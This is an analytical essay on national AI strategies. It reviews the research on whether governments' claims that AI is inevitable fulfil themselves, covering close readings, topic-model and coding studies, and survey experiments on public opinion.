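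The claim that AI is inevitable is less accurate for all the governments together than for any one of them. China cites other countries' strategies as a reason for its own, and American officials want to stay ahead of whoever is catching up. If every government reasons this way, each is right that the others won't stop, partly because they all reason this way. Merton's two nations that arm against each other because they expect a war are in the same position. The strategies show that governments gave this reason in public, but not whether any of them would have held back without it.

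Bareis later offered a more general account of why governments contradict themselves. A government has to win re-election, keep the economy growing, respect the constitution and maintain its military strength. These demands conflict, and Bareis, following the German political sociologist Claus Offe, argues that a government can manage the conflict but never resolve it. If that is right, we should expect AI strategies to be inconsistent, because a government uses the same document to assure investors that the technology is certain to succeed and voters that someone is in control.

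### Four visions of what AI is for

Although the argument is similar in all four countries, Bareis and Katzenbach found that the futures it leads to are "remarkably different".

The German government's vision centres on manufacturing, under the brand "AI made in Germany". The government also promises "self-determination for each and every citizen", echoing the country's constitution. The French government's vision is humanist. It wanted AI to detect diseases early and make city transport cleaner, and Macron alluded to Descartes and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. The French vision also has a commercial side. In the expert report behind it, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani recommended that France build on its economy's comparative advantages.

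Trump's officials described AI as a way to "empower the American worker" and promised to get the government out of industry's way. Bareis and Katzenbach read the Chinese vision as one of social order. They quote a passage in which the drafters say AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable.

That passage is genuine and just as alarming in context, but the full plan, in DigiChina's translation, also contains much that fits the paper's reading less well. One of its four basic principles is "Market-Dominant", under which companies choose the technology and the government plans, supports and regulates. The section that promises an "all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment" covers schools, hospitals and care for the elderly before policing. The plan also lists "violations of personal privacy" among the problems that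 AI may cause. None of this refutes the reading, since a government can want both elder care and surveillance, but it makes the contrast between a free-market America and a controlling China less sharp than it appears in the paper.

Researchers' choice of quotations can also weaken their own case. To illustrate uncertainty in China, Bareis and Katzenbach quote a passage on ageing and the environment from the country's AI plan. The plan's next paragraph, which begins with "the uncertainties in the development of AI", would have supported their point better.

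Later studies have revised the picture of the four visions. Hälterlein, in *Imagining and Governing Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the German strategy as "ordoliberal", after the German school of economic thought in which the state sets and enforces the rules of competition and leaves firms to compete within them. In this interpretation, leadership in Germany mostly means making rules, and there is little tension between a market-driven technology and a state that claims to be in charge.

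Guy Paltieli looks at what strategies in democratic countries expect of citizens, who hardly appear in the sequence from inevitability to leadership. The governments suggest that AI can help democracies with their difficulties. They describe citizens as independent owners of their personal data, but also expect them to share it for the common good. This matters for self-fulfilment because the future the strategies describe depends on citizens' cooperation. If citizens are truly free to refuse and enough of them do, the government won't get the data, and the AI services it described may never work well.

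A national strategy also presents only the government's vision. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. The comparison led them to reject the idea that a nation has a single view of AI. Katzenbach co-wrote both studies, and the second qualifies the first. A strategy fulfils itself only if people outside the ministry act on it, and many of them have their own ideas about what AI is for.

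### Whether the visions lock countries in

The boldest claim in Bareis and Katzenbach's 2021 paper is about lock-in, but they are less consistent about it than the paper's many citations might suggest. In the abstract, they present lock-in as a result. In the body, they write that path dependence "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road", and that turning talk into technology meets much resistance and many unforeseen obstacles. In the conclusion, they say that fundamental questions already seem to be closing.

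They offer little evidence for the stronger versions of the claim. They make the true and important point that governments attach money to their visions, but they report no amounts and do not trace any of the money to a laboratory, data centre or company. They also do not measure outcomes, identify an alternative that a government gave up, or estimate what it would have cost to change course.

China's plan itself hardly mentions new money. In the chapter on resources, as translated by DigiChina, the drafters tell officials to "fully use existing finances" and to attract private investment, but they name no sum. The figures in the plan are mostly targets for the size of the AI industry. Chinese ministries and provinces may well have spent heavily afterwards, but a researcher would have to show that they did so because of the plan.

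The study's design makes the claim hard to test even in principle, because all four governments make the same argument and there is no country without it for comparison. The governments' visions do vary, but Bareis and Katzenbach say that the visions reflect the "vast cultural, political, and economic differences" between the countries. Germany, for example, had a large manufacturing sector long before it had an AI strategy. If German AI ends up mainly in factories, that sector could explain both the vision and the outcome.

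A better test would be a country whose government changed its vision while the economy stayed much the same. The United States comes close. When Joe Biden replaced Trump in 2021, the new administration announced a research task force and wrote that prosperity depends on investment in "our technological leadership". Bareis and Katzenbach take this as a continuation of the earlier story. Lock-in could explain that continuity, but so could both presidents having the same industry to promote and the same rival to worry about, and a single announcement is weak evidence.

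### Stories that changed

Hendawy and Olalere (2026), in *Mediatization of National AI Strategies*, compare the Egyptian government's two strategies and find that its account of AI changed. In their reading, the first, from 2021, treats AI as a tool for economic growth and regional competitiveness, with citizens as passive beneficiaries, while the second, for 2025 to 2030, gives more space to accountability, public participation and AI models for the Arabic language.

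But the paper is a conference draft, and its evidence is shaky. The researchers announce interviews with policymakers but report none, and they left an unfilled template where they should explain why they chose Egypt. They also attribute the change to media coverage of AI's risks without analysing any coverage.

The quotations are a more serious problem, because several do not sound like government prose. One, which the paper attributes to page 15 of the first strategy, criticizes that strategy for "little emphasis on public engagement or ethical oversight". Few governments publish such criticism of a strategy in the strategy itself. Another, supposedly from page 40 of the second strategy, calls for "longitudinal and comparative case studies" and closely matches a sentence in the paper's introduction. Until someone checks these passages against the originals, the paper is weak evidence of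 what the Egyptian government wrote in either strategy.

*Narratives of Tech Wars*, a working paper by the German political scientists Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), looks more carefully at the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union. It breaks them down like stories. The setting is the kind of world the government describes, which can be confrontational, competitive or cooperative. The protagonists are the other powers and their supposed motives. The plot is what the government wants from AI and how it intends to get it.

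The researchers' first results came from 15 Chinese documents and contained all three kinds of setting. The drafters linked AI to national security, but wrote much more about markets, patents and leading companies, and in places asked for cooperation on standards and research. The drafters almost never named the United States or the EU, so the researchers had to infer from context who phrases like "major developed countries" referred to.

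Lambach and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the popular phrase "AI Arms Race" was a misnomer and that official language about AI was becoming more sober. They also described a worst case, which they thought very unlikely, in which the powers trap themselves in "a security dilemma of their own making", with each side reacting to threats that have little material basis. That would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

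In their finished study, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) write that the narratives reinforce expectations of an intensifying "AI race" between the United States and China. This suggests that the sober trend they had noticed earlier did not last, although the comparison is imperfect because the early results covered only China and a race for leadership need not be an arms race.

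The study also suggests that governments argue differently about competition. The EU comes out "more as a bystander" to the race between the two great powers, and wants to lead in setting norms and standards. A government that competes to write the rules will fund different things from one that competes to build the most powerful systems, even if both strategies use the word "competition" equally often.

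Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues suggest status as a possible motive, because great powers are expected to have advanced technology. A government seeking status might publish a confident strategy and spend money on AI without believing its own economic forecasts. In that case, replacing the forecasts with cautious ones would not change the spending.

### What the drafters were trying to do

A text is poor evidence of its drafters' intentions unless they state them, as they occasionally do. The 2017 Chinese plan has a section on "public opinion guidance". In DigiChina's translation, officials are to use old and new media so that the healthy development of AI will "become a consensus in all of society" and everyone will join in. Bareis and Katzenbach had to infer that governments use strategies to win commitment to AI, but the Chinese plan explicitly lists this as a government task.

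For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2026), Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler read 22 European strategies, conducted three interviews and observed three drafting committees over six months. They conclude that drafters use rhetoric deliberately and write for the general public as well as for officials.

Bucher and colleagues found three kinds of story in the strategies. Governments attach widely shared values to AI, connect it to national culture and everyday life, and set fear against hope to create a sense of urgency. Claims of inevitability support the third kind. They argue that a warning about falling behind is more frightening once readers accept that the technology's momentum is hard to resist.

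The study calls the overall effect "entrainment", meaning that readers come to feel and think in line with the text. It acknowledges that it did not measure readers' feelings or trace any effect on behaviour, so it is good evidence that officials try to move their readers but no evidence that they succeed.

Bareis has since become more suspicious of the officials. The dissertation argues that "hype" describes what governments do better than words like "vision" and "forecast", which are too innocent. In this account, someone who hypes a technology does not care whether the claims are true as long as they attract followers and money, which is not exactly lying. Whether a prophecy fulfils itself does not depend on the speaker's sincerity.

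Whether a claim is hype depends partly on whether it is true, which close reading can't settle. To support the charge of hype, Bareis describes the language models behind chatbots as "surprisingly weak" outside certain tasks and unable to do simple arithmetic. That no longer describes current models. The Chinese plan's opening claim, that AI will profoundly change society, was easy to call hype in 2021 and is easier to defend as a forecast in 2026, although its wording hasn't changed.

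### Selecting quotations and agreeing on what they mean

One strength of close reading is that anyone can check it, because the strategies are public. A critic who thinks a researcher has quoted unfairly can look for the passages the researcher left out.

The Chinese plan can support very different portraits of the country, depending on which sentences are quoted. DigiChina's translation includes statements that "there is still a gap" between China and developed countries, that the country lacks "major original results" in basic theory, and that the supply of top talent is "far from meeting demand". A researcher could use these to portray China as an anxious latecomer, with every quotation accurate and in context. Bareis and Katzenbach use different sentences from the same document to portray a state bent on social control.

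To guard against this, a researcher can decide in advance what would count against her reading, search for it and report what she finds. For inevitability, that would mean passages where a government treats adopting AI as optional or recommends doing without it in some area. Bareis and Katzenbach do not report such a search. They also don't say how often each theme appears, so a reader cannot tell whether inevitability recurs throughout a strategy or appears only on its opening page. Coding or topic modelling is better suited than close reading to answering that question.

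It is also unclear whether a second reader would have found the same four building blocks. The 2021 paper has two authors, but a table of contributions in Bareis's dissertation credits Bareis with all of the analysis. The paper mentions no comparison between independent readers.

Lambach and two colleagues all read the same three texts, one from each power, then compared their results and revised their categories. They repeated the exercise with three documents before coding the rest. They did not publish a figure for how well they agreed.

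A figure for how often readers agree has to allow for chance. Suppose two readers each go through 100 passages and decide whether the drafters present AI as inevitable in each one. Each reader says yes to 50, and they give the same answer on 80. Two people who said yes at random half the time would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than guessing.

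Many interpretive researchers would reject this standard. They judge a reading by whether it makes sense of the whole text, including its odd parts, and point out that readers with the same training can agree on a mistake. The objection is reasonable for a subtle interpretation of one speech. It is less convincing for the claim that four governments make the same argument, because that claim depends on sorting passages from different countries into the same categories, and another reader might sort them differently.

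Bucher and colleagues found a similar mixture of momentum, fear, hope and leadership in a much larger set of strategies, which gives the earlier finding some support. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Bucher and colleagues had read the earlier paper, which they cite, and the same Norwegian research project funded both. A stronger test would be to give the original 14 documents to people who had never heard of the four building blocks and see whether they identified similar ones.

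## Comparisons of many strategies by coding and topic models

Bareis and Katzenbach found the same argument in 14 documents from four countries. Larger comparisons can show whether other governments make it too and whether strategies differ enough for researchers to compare their effects.

Researchers have compared dozens of strategies at a time, some by hand and some by computer, and they disagree about how similar the strategies are. Much of the disagreement arises because they count different things.

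### How a topic model works

A topic model is a statistical program that sorts the words in a set of documents into themes that no one has specified in advance. It first discards word order, so each strategy becomes a list of word counts.

The model assumes that every document mixes a fixed number of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words and there are two topics, A and B:

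| | growth | start-ups | privacy | fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Topic B | 10% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Expected counts in a 100-word strategy that is 70% A and 30% B | 38 | 28 | 22 | 12 |

The 38 comes from 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10. In practice the computer has only the counts and has to infer the topics and mixtures from them. It starts with random topics and a random mixture for each strategy, then adjusts both until the observed counts are as probable as it can make them. One strategy would not be enough, because many pairs of topics could produce the same four counts. A second strategy with counts of 22, 12, 38 and 28 helps, because "growth" and "start-ups" fall together while "privacy" and "fairness" rise. With the topics in the table, the second strategy is 30% A.

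Structural topic modelling adds facts about each document, such as its country and date, and estimates how the mix of topics varies with them. Suppose strategies from 2018 devote an average of 65% of their text to topic A, and those from 2024 devote 35%. If a strategy from 2024 is too short to give a clear estimate, the model moves its estimated share of topic A towards 35%. Researchers can use the model to examine whether a theme became more prominent over time or is more common in some countries.

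The computer does not label topics, so someone has to work out that topic A is about business by looking at its most typical words and reading the strategies that use it most. One researcher might name it "economic opportunity" and another "deregulation".

Researchers also choose the number of topics. *Same same but different* (Mettler, Miscione and colleagues, 2024) applied a simpler topic model, which did not use countries or dates, to 27 governments' plans for digital transformation in general. The researchers tried numbers of topics from 2 to 20 and settled on eight, although 16 did about as well on their measure of whether a topic's main words tend to occur in the same documents. They then turned each topic into a narrative with a setting, characters, a plot and a moral, so the finding that there are eight narratives is partly a result of their choice. In the "outmoded government" narrative,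 for example, old structures and isolated departments stop the state from using digital technology, and the moral is reform.

A topic model that ignores word order cannot distinguish "The state must lead and firms must follow" from "Firms must lead and the state must follow". Researchers also usually delete common function words before fitting the model, and standard lists of these words often include "will" and "could", which distinguish a prediction from a possibility. Topic models are therefore much more useful for finding out what a strategy is about than whether its drafters present AI as inevitable.

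### Six narratives in 33 countries

In *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, Guenduez and Mettler (2023) applied structural topic modelling to the AI policies of 33 countries and interpreted the results as six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time. In their reading, governments tend either to play down the risks of AI or to celebrate its opportunities.

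This supports the idea that governments draw on a common stock of stories about AI in different proportions, but it doesn't show that they all tell the same story. Guenduez and Mettler's interpretation also varies between versions of their abstract. One version lists four roles that governments want to play (enabler, leader, regulator and user), while another lists only the first three.

The results also depend on when governments wrote the documents. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a computer analysis of 12 of the earliest national strategies, which gave more space to leadership. Chirita and Chirita (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, report that EU members' strategies later shifted from economic opportunity towards governance and risk. Their paper is not careful (it cites "Cancel Outed, 2024" as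 a source), but the shift is plausible because the EU was writing and passing its AI Act over those years. Governments therefore had a new law to discuss, whether or not their view of the future had changed.

### What people find when they code by hand

In manual coding, researchers write a codebook, which is a list of themes with rules for recognising them, then read every document and record which themes are present. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies this way. They searched 205 countries and territories, found strategies in 95, and excluded those that were not public or not in English. They counted each version of an updated strategy separately.

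Nearly all the strategies support AI research (71 of 74) and the ethical use of AI (68). Most aim to build national capacity (61) and to make the country a leader in AI (59). Only 23 include human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation.

The 59 strategies that aim at leadership are a problem for any simple theory of self-fulfilment. Every country can achieve widespread use of AI at the same time, but they can't all lead unless governments define leadership very loosely. Most of these strategies will therefore fail in that aim, however many people believe them.

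A yes-or-no code also hides differences between passages, since news, a promise and a funded programme can all receive the same code. Faveri and Bhasin's evidence that Spain's 2024 strategy supports research includes a statement that several universities "have created new courses" in AI, which is a report of what universities had already done.

Faveri and Bhasin saved the passage behind each coding decision, which makes their work easy to check, but they don't report how often independent coders agreed. Such figures are hard to interpret when almost every strategy contains a theme. Suppose two coders each find support for research in 71 of the 74 strategies. If they agree on one strategy that lacks it but disagree about four others, they agree on 70 strategies, or 95%. But if each had chosen 71 strategies at random, they would still have agreed on about 92%, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects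 for chance, is only about 0.3. Their coding would therefore be a poor guide to which strategies leave research out.

The claim that strategies are converging, and faster since 2020, is less well supported than the counts. Faveri and Bhasin define convergence as governments starting from different positions and moving closer together. Yet they report that building capacity and becoming a leader were goals in every year, which suggests that the strategies were similar on these points from the start.

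Faveri and Bhasin also chart the number of strategies that contain a theme each year, rather than the percentage. Their set has 5 strategies from 2018, 18 from 2019 and 9 from 2020, so a theme that appeared in every strategy would seem to surge in 2019 and halve in 2020. They acknowledge this, and point out that percentages would also mislead in years with only a few strategies.

A low count for a goal doesn't show that the strategies diverge on it either. Of the 74 strategies, 15 include national security as a goal and 59 include becoming an AI leader. On a yes-or-no measure, the strategies are as alike on security as on leadership, because 59 omit the first goal and 59 include the second.

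The security figure may reflect the sample more than governments' priorities. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), which uses a different sample and codebook, finds national security among the objectives of 45% of strategies, more than double the 20% here. Faveri and Bhasin, who excluded defence strategies, suggest that governments may discuss security in those documents.

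### Fear, hope and the public

Bucher and colleagues coded 1,068 pages of European strategies from September 2017 to February 2020 for emotion instead of policy. They mapped each document's structure, then collected emotionally charged passages and grouped them into their three kinds of story. The Czech drafters, for example, tied AI to national culture by pointing out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". The Belgian drafters combined hope and fear, writing "We live in exciting times" and, soon afterwards, "we are at risk of falling behind".

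The researchers then checked their reading with VADER, a program that scores sentences by their positive and negative words. Most sentences scored as neutral or positive, but most documents also had some negative ones. The Austrian and Icelandic strategies had more than most. Iceland's negative sentences came early, while emotional language in the German strategy grew stronger towards the end.

This sentiment check adds little. VADER's designers built it for social media posts, and its word list scores "intelligence" as positive, so a sentence may score as positive merely because it mentions artificial intelligence, unless researchers remove the word first. A dry list of legal risks can likewise score as negative because of its vocabulary.

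Bucher and colleagues also write that national strategies are "widely used as publicly accessible reference points" in debates on responsible AI. This would be important if true, because people must know about a text before it can coordinate their expectations. But the evidence comes from people who helped to write the strategies. One policy adviser said that officials turn them into dossiers and videos for the public. A researcher could check whether the public took any notice by counting references to the strategies in newspapers, parliamentary debates and company reports.

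### Four groups that cut across the usual blocs

Commentators often sort AI policy into an American model led by innovation, a European one led by regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Antoine and Chalmers compared this division with the latest strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate), using a method that can match passages with similar meanings even if the words differ. They then grouped countries with similar profiles:

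| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Austria, Denmark, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, with the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Singapore |
| Light on all eight themes | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

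The usual blocs are clearly a bad guide to what governments emphasise in their strategies, but they may still be a reasonable guide to what governments do. Germany is in the same group as Saudi Arabia and a different group from Austria, but the EU's AI Act applies in both Germany and Austria, while companies in Saudi Arabia face different laws.

The groups are also compatible with the near-unanimity that Faveri and Bhasin found. A strategy with one paragraph on ethics and one with three chapters on it both count as including ethics, but they would differ greatly in emphasis, which is what Antoine and Chalmers measured.

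Almost all the plans look alike on a third measure. Mettler and colleagues represented each digital plan as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the meanings of its words, and calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The scores ran from 0.892 to 0.995, and the plans of the United States and Sierra Leone scored 0.988. The researchers concluded that such policies are almost independent of context.

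I would need a simple calculation to trust that conclusion less, and two numbers per document are enough for one.

Suppose two plans each score 10 on what all official prose has in common, but on a particular theme the first scores 3 and the second scores 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the first plan gives the theme three times the weight. Before reading much into a similarity of 0.988, a researcher should check how similar a digital plan is to an unrelated government document, such as a forestry plan.

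### Whether governments copy one another

Copying matters to the argument about self-fulfilment because it is one way a strategy could affect other countries. A government that warns of a global race may prompt others to publish their own strategies, which would then make the warning look right.

Borrowing between strategies also reduces the amount of evidence they provide. In 1889 the British scientist Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies because some might have borrowed their customs from others, and so would not be independent cases. Similarly, a researcher would learn little more from 74 strategies adapted from one template than from a single strategy.

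Some borrowing is open. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, looks to Britain, Denmark, France, Singapore and others for ideas that the Netherlands could use. Elsewhere, scholars mostly infer copying from resemblance. Mettler and colleagues found that Japan's digital plan is closer to Denmark's than Sweden's is. They suggest, while admitting that this is speculation, that Japan followed Denmark because it topped a United Nations ranking of digital government.

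Governments can also produce similar texts because they hired the same consultants, started from the same international document or described the same technology. Bucher and colleagues quote a passage from Norway's strategy that lists values such as transparency and accountability and attributes them to a recommendation by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Another government could have the same list without having seen Norway's. Radu found that most of the 25 governments in that comparison defer to existing international standards, which makes shared sources likely.

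International rankings may have a similar effect. Erkkila (2023) argues that policy metrics lead governments to discuss AI as a revolution but treat it as a matter of competitiveness and talent. Governments that want to climb the same ranking have a reason to write about what it measures.

Officials may prefer strategies that resemble those of other countries. Bucher and colleagues, drawing on Guenduez and Mettler, suggest that standard narratives protect policymakers from blame, because an unusual national story is easier for opponents to attack. If so, similar strategies are weak evidence that governments share expectations.

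The European Commission's plan of December 2018 called for every member state to have a strategy by mid-2019, and 2019 is the busiest year in Faveri and Bhasin's data. Some of that year's activity was probably a response to the deadline.

Dates also bear on Faveri and Bhasin's finding that African strategies closely match the African Union's. They suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the regional strategy as a blueprint. But the African Union adopted it only in July 2024, so Egypt's first strategy, from 2021, cannot have copied it. If Egypt's 2021 strategy matches the African Union's as closely as its 2025 strategy does, the blueprint explanation is weaker, and the African Union may have borrowed from Egypt instead.

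The fact that one strategy came out before another is only weak evidence that it influenced the later one. American reports on AI came out in late 2016, months before China's plan, but so did many other things that could have influenced the plan. A technical advance can also prompt many governments to write about the same thing at once. For instance, after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, governments had reason to discuss chatbots without reading each other's strategies. Copying would be more plausible if countries with close ties to an early mover changed their strategies sooner than countries with weaker ties but the same access to the technology.

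A text-reuse test looks for copied wording. A program lists every run of, say, eight consecutive words in each strategy and searches for runs that appear in more than one document, leaving out quotations and the names of laws and organisations. Two officials might independently write that AI will transform the economy, but they are unlikely to write the same unusual sentence. Shared mistakes, such as an identical misquoted statistic, are even better evidence of copying, because writing about the same technology does not explain them.

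Suppose a 2022 strategy shares 30 unusual runs of words with another country's 2021 strategy. If 25 of them also appear in a 2019 OECD document, both governments probably used that document. If four of the other five appear in an earlier brochure by a consulting firm that both governments hired, only one run is left to suggest that the later government copied the earlier one.

If the strategies share ideas but almost no wording, with each other or with any earlier document, the technology they all address becomes a better explanation for their similarities. Copying would still be possible, since officials can paraphrase and translation hides copied sentences. Faveri and Bhasin establish what governments wrote and when, but say the causes of the similarities remain underexplored.

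### Why frequency is not influence

The amount of text a strategy gives a theme is a poor measure of that theme's effect on events. Canada's commitment of C$50 million to an AI safety institute takes up very little of *AI for All*, so a topic model would give it almost no weight. It could still affect events more than several pages about the promise of AI, because officials can spend the money.

The same problem arises when researchers judge a government's sincerity by what its strategy mentions. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing" because 68 strategies endorse ethical AI while far fewer mention human rights or human dignity. But a government may protect those rights through laws that it saw no need to repeat in its AI strategy, and another may mention them throughout its strategy without enforcing them.

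## Surveys and experiments on whether the narratives change minds

A strategy can fulfil itself through expectations only if it changes what somebody believes. Survey experiments can test whether it does, while counting themes shows only what governments wrote. These experiments randomly assign who reads a message, so a difference in answers too large to be due to chance must come from the message.

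Most such experiments on AI have sampled the general public. The messages they test resemble themes in national strategies, such as rivalry with China or the promise of growth and jobs, but are usually not quoted from one.

### Messages about an arms race

In June 2018, less than a year after China published its AI plan, the survey firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out whichever results look interesting. An AI ethics fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the research.

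All participants first read that analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group then went straight to the questions, while the others read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official, and its message was that the US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

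Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Neither the official's call to stay ahead of China, which comes closest to the language of national strategies, nor Hawking's appeal had a detectable effect on either answer. Only the Musk article did, and it lowered support for military investment.

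The size of that effect is unclear. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter on the same survey, reports a 27% fall, but the summary of the full report calls the decrease slight. The 27% figure may be a mistake for 0.27 points on the answer scale.

The null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. If that sentence alone made people more hawkish, it did so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The experiment therefore tested only what a further article adds to the race narrative. The groups were also fairly small, with about 500 people in each. For a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is roughly six percentage points, so researchers would usually have missed a real shift of three points.

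Respondents did not see staying ahead and cooperating as alternatives. The correlation between their two answers was −0.05, so someone who wanted to keep up with China was about as likely as anyone else to favour working with it.

### Longer messages and larger samples

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes an experiment that used single sentences about AI. Of the people who read that AI can improve lives, 59% supported developing it, compared with 55% of those who read that it could spell the end of humanity and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect. Later researchers found larger effects when they gave people more to read.

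In May 2024, American researchers had people read mock news articles of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Beliefs about AI's impact became more positive by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale among people who read about the benefits, and more negative by 0.80 points among those who read about the risks. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits did not reduce it.

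These estimates may be slightly off because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group and fewer than 900 in each of the other groups, and the remaining readers were probably more patient than the control group.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used texts that resemble a strategy more closely. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed some of them an invented political statement about AI and automation. The optimistic version forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic version forecast fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

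Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The optimistic statement also raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. A confident government text can therefore increase support for the kind of spending it proposes, but on these figures only about one reader in thirty changes their mind.

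The researchers also offered people real petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Most surveys about AI record only what people say, so this gap is a reason to be cautious about their results.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that people's beliefs about AI's effect on the environment changed much more than their views on regulation. They surveyed 2,142 Americans, most of whom first read a short text about either the energy that AI can save or the energy it consumes. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by 4 points after the positive text, which could be chance, and rose by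 5 after the negative one. The results were similar whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

The positive text also raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points and made people more inclined to choose an AI-enabled thermostat. A self-fulfilling strategy needs this sequence, in which a favourable description leads to a belief and then to adoption. But the text was about saving energy in buildings, which is the purpose of such thermostats, and nobody had to buy one. The text did not make people plan to use AI more in general.

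### Telling people that AI is coming

None of these experiments isolates inevitability, the first element in Bareis and Katzenbach's account of the strategies. An optimistic article differs from a neutral one in its facts as well as in how certain it sounds. A researcher could separate the two by giving everyone the same forecast, but telling one group that it will happen whatever anyone does and another that it depends on people's choices. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* argues that narratives of inevitability diminish people's sense of agency and classifies the ways people have defied them, but it does not test the effect.

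In the closest test, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2018 survey, assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts taken together made people more worried about unemployment, but nearer dates generally did not worry them more than distant ones. The forecasts also did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, which suggests that people can accept that a change is coming without wanting the government to respond differently.

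Grand forecasts also do badly as campaign messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction and similar risks had the least.

A forecast may affect people more by discouraging them than by persuading them. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs describe experiments on about 1,200 people in Britain and another 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy, and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future, than those who read that it creates jobs. This compares the two messages with each other, so either could have caused the difference.

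Battiston and colleagues found that optimism can discourage people too. In their experiment, the optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign any petition. If that is right, a government could face less opposition to its AI plans without persuading anyone, because fewer people would take part.

In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI "is not predetermined". This remedy is plausible, but the experiment on inevitability needed to support it is still missing.

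The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on wording, likewise recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments on 7,867 adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot. The experiments tested messages that explained what AI is and how it can be biased, so they are at best indirect evidence about inevitability. In a separate pilot with 250 people, 21% said that reading a one-sentence definition had changed their understanding of AI. Many people's views were evidently unsettled, which makes them easy to change in a survey and probably just as easy to change back.

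### What Americans say about leading the world

Opinion polls can show whether the public agrees with a narrative, but not whether the narrative changed anyone's mind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June for Pew's own research, and 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) puts the figure at 72%, based on 2,000 people. RAND, a research institute, initiated the work and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

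The two results differ largely because the organisations used different cut-offs. RAND asked for a score from 0 to 10 and counted everyone who gave at least 6. Counting only scores of 8 or more would have given 56%. Pew offered "somewhat" important as a middle answer, which 34% chose, and adding them to the 43% gives 77%.

Many Americans also think their country is behind. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the US was, and a third were not sure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll by the London consultancy Public First in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead. These beliefs are consistent with official warnings about falling behind, but people could equally have formed them from news coverage or from using Chinese products.

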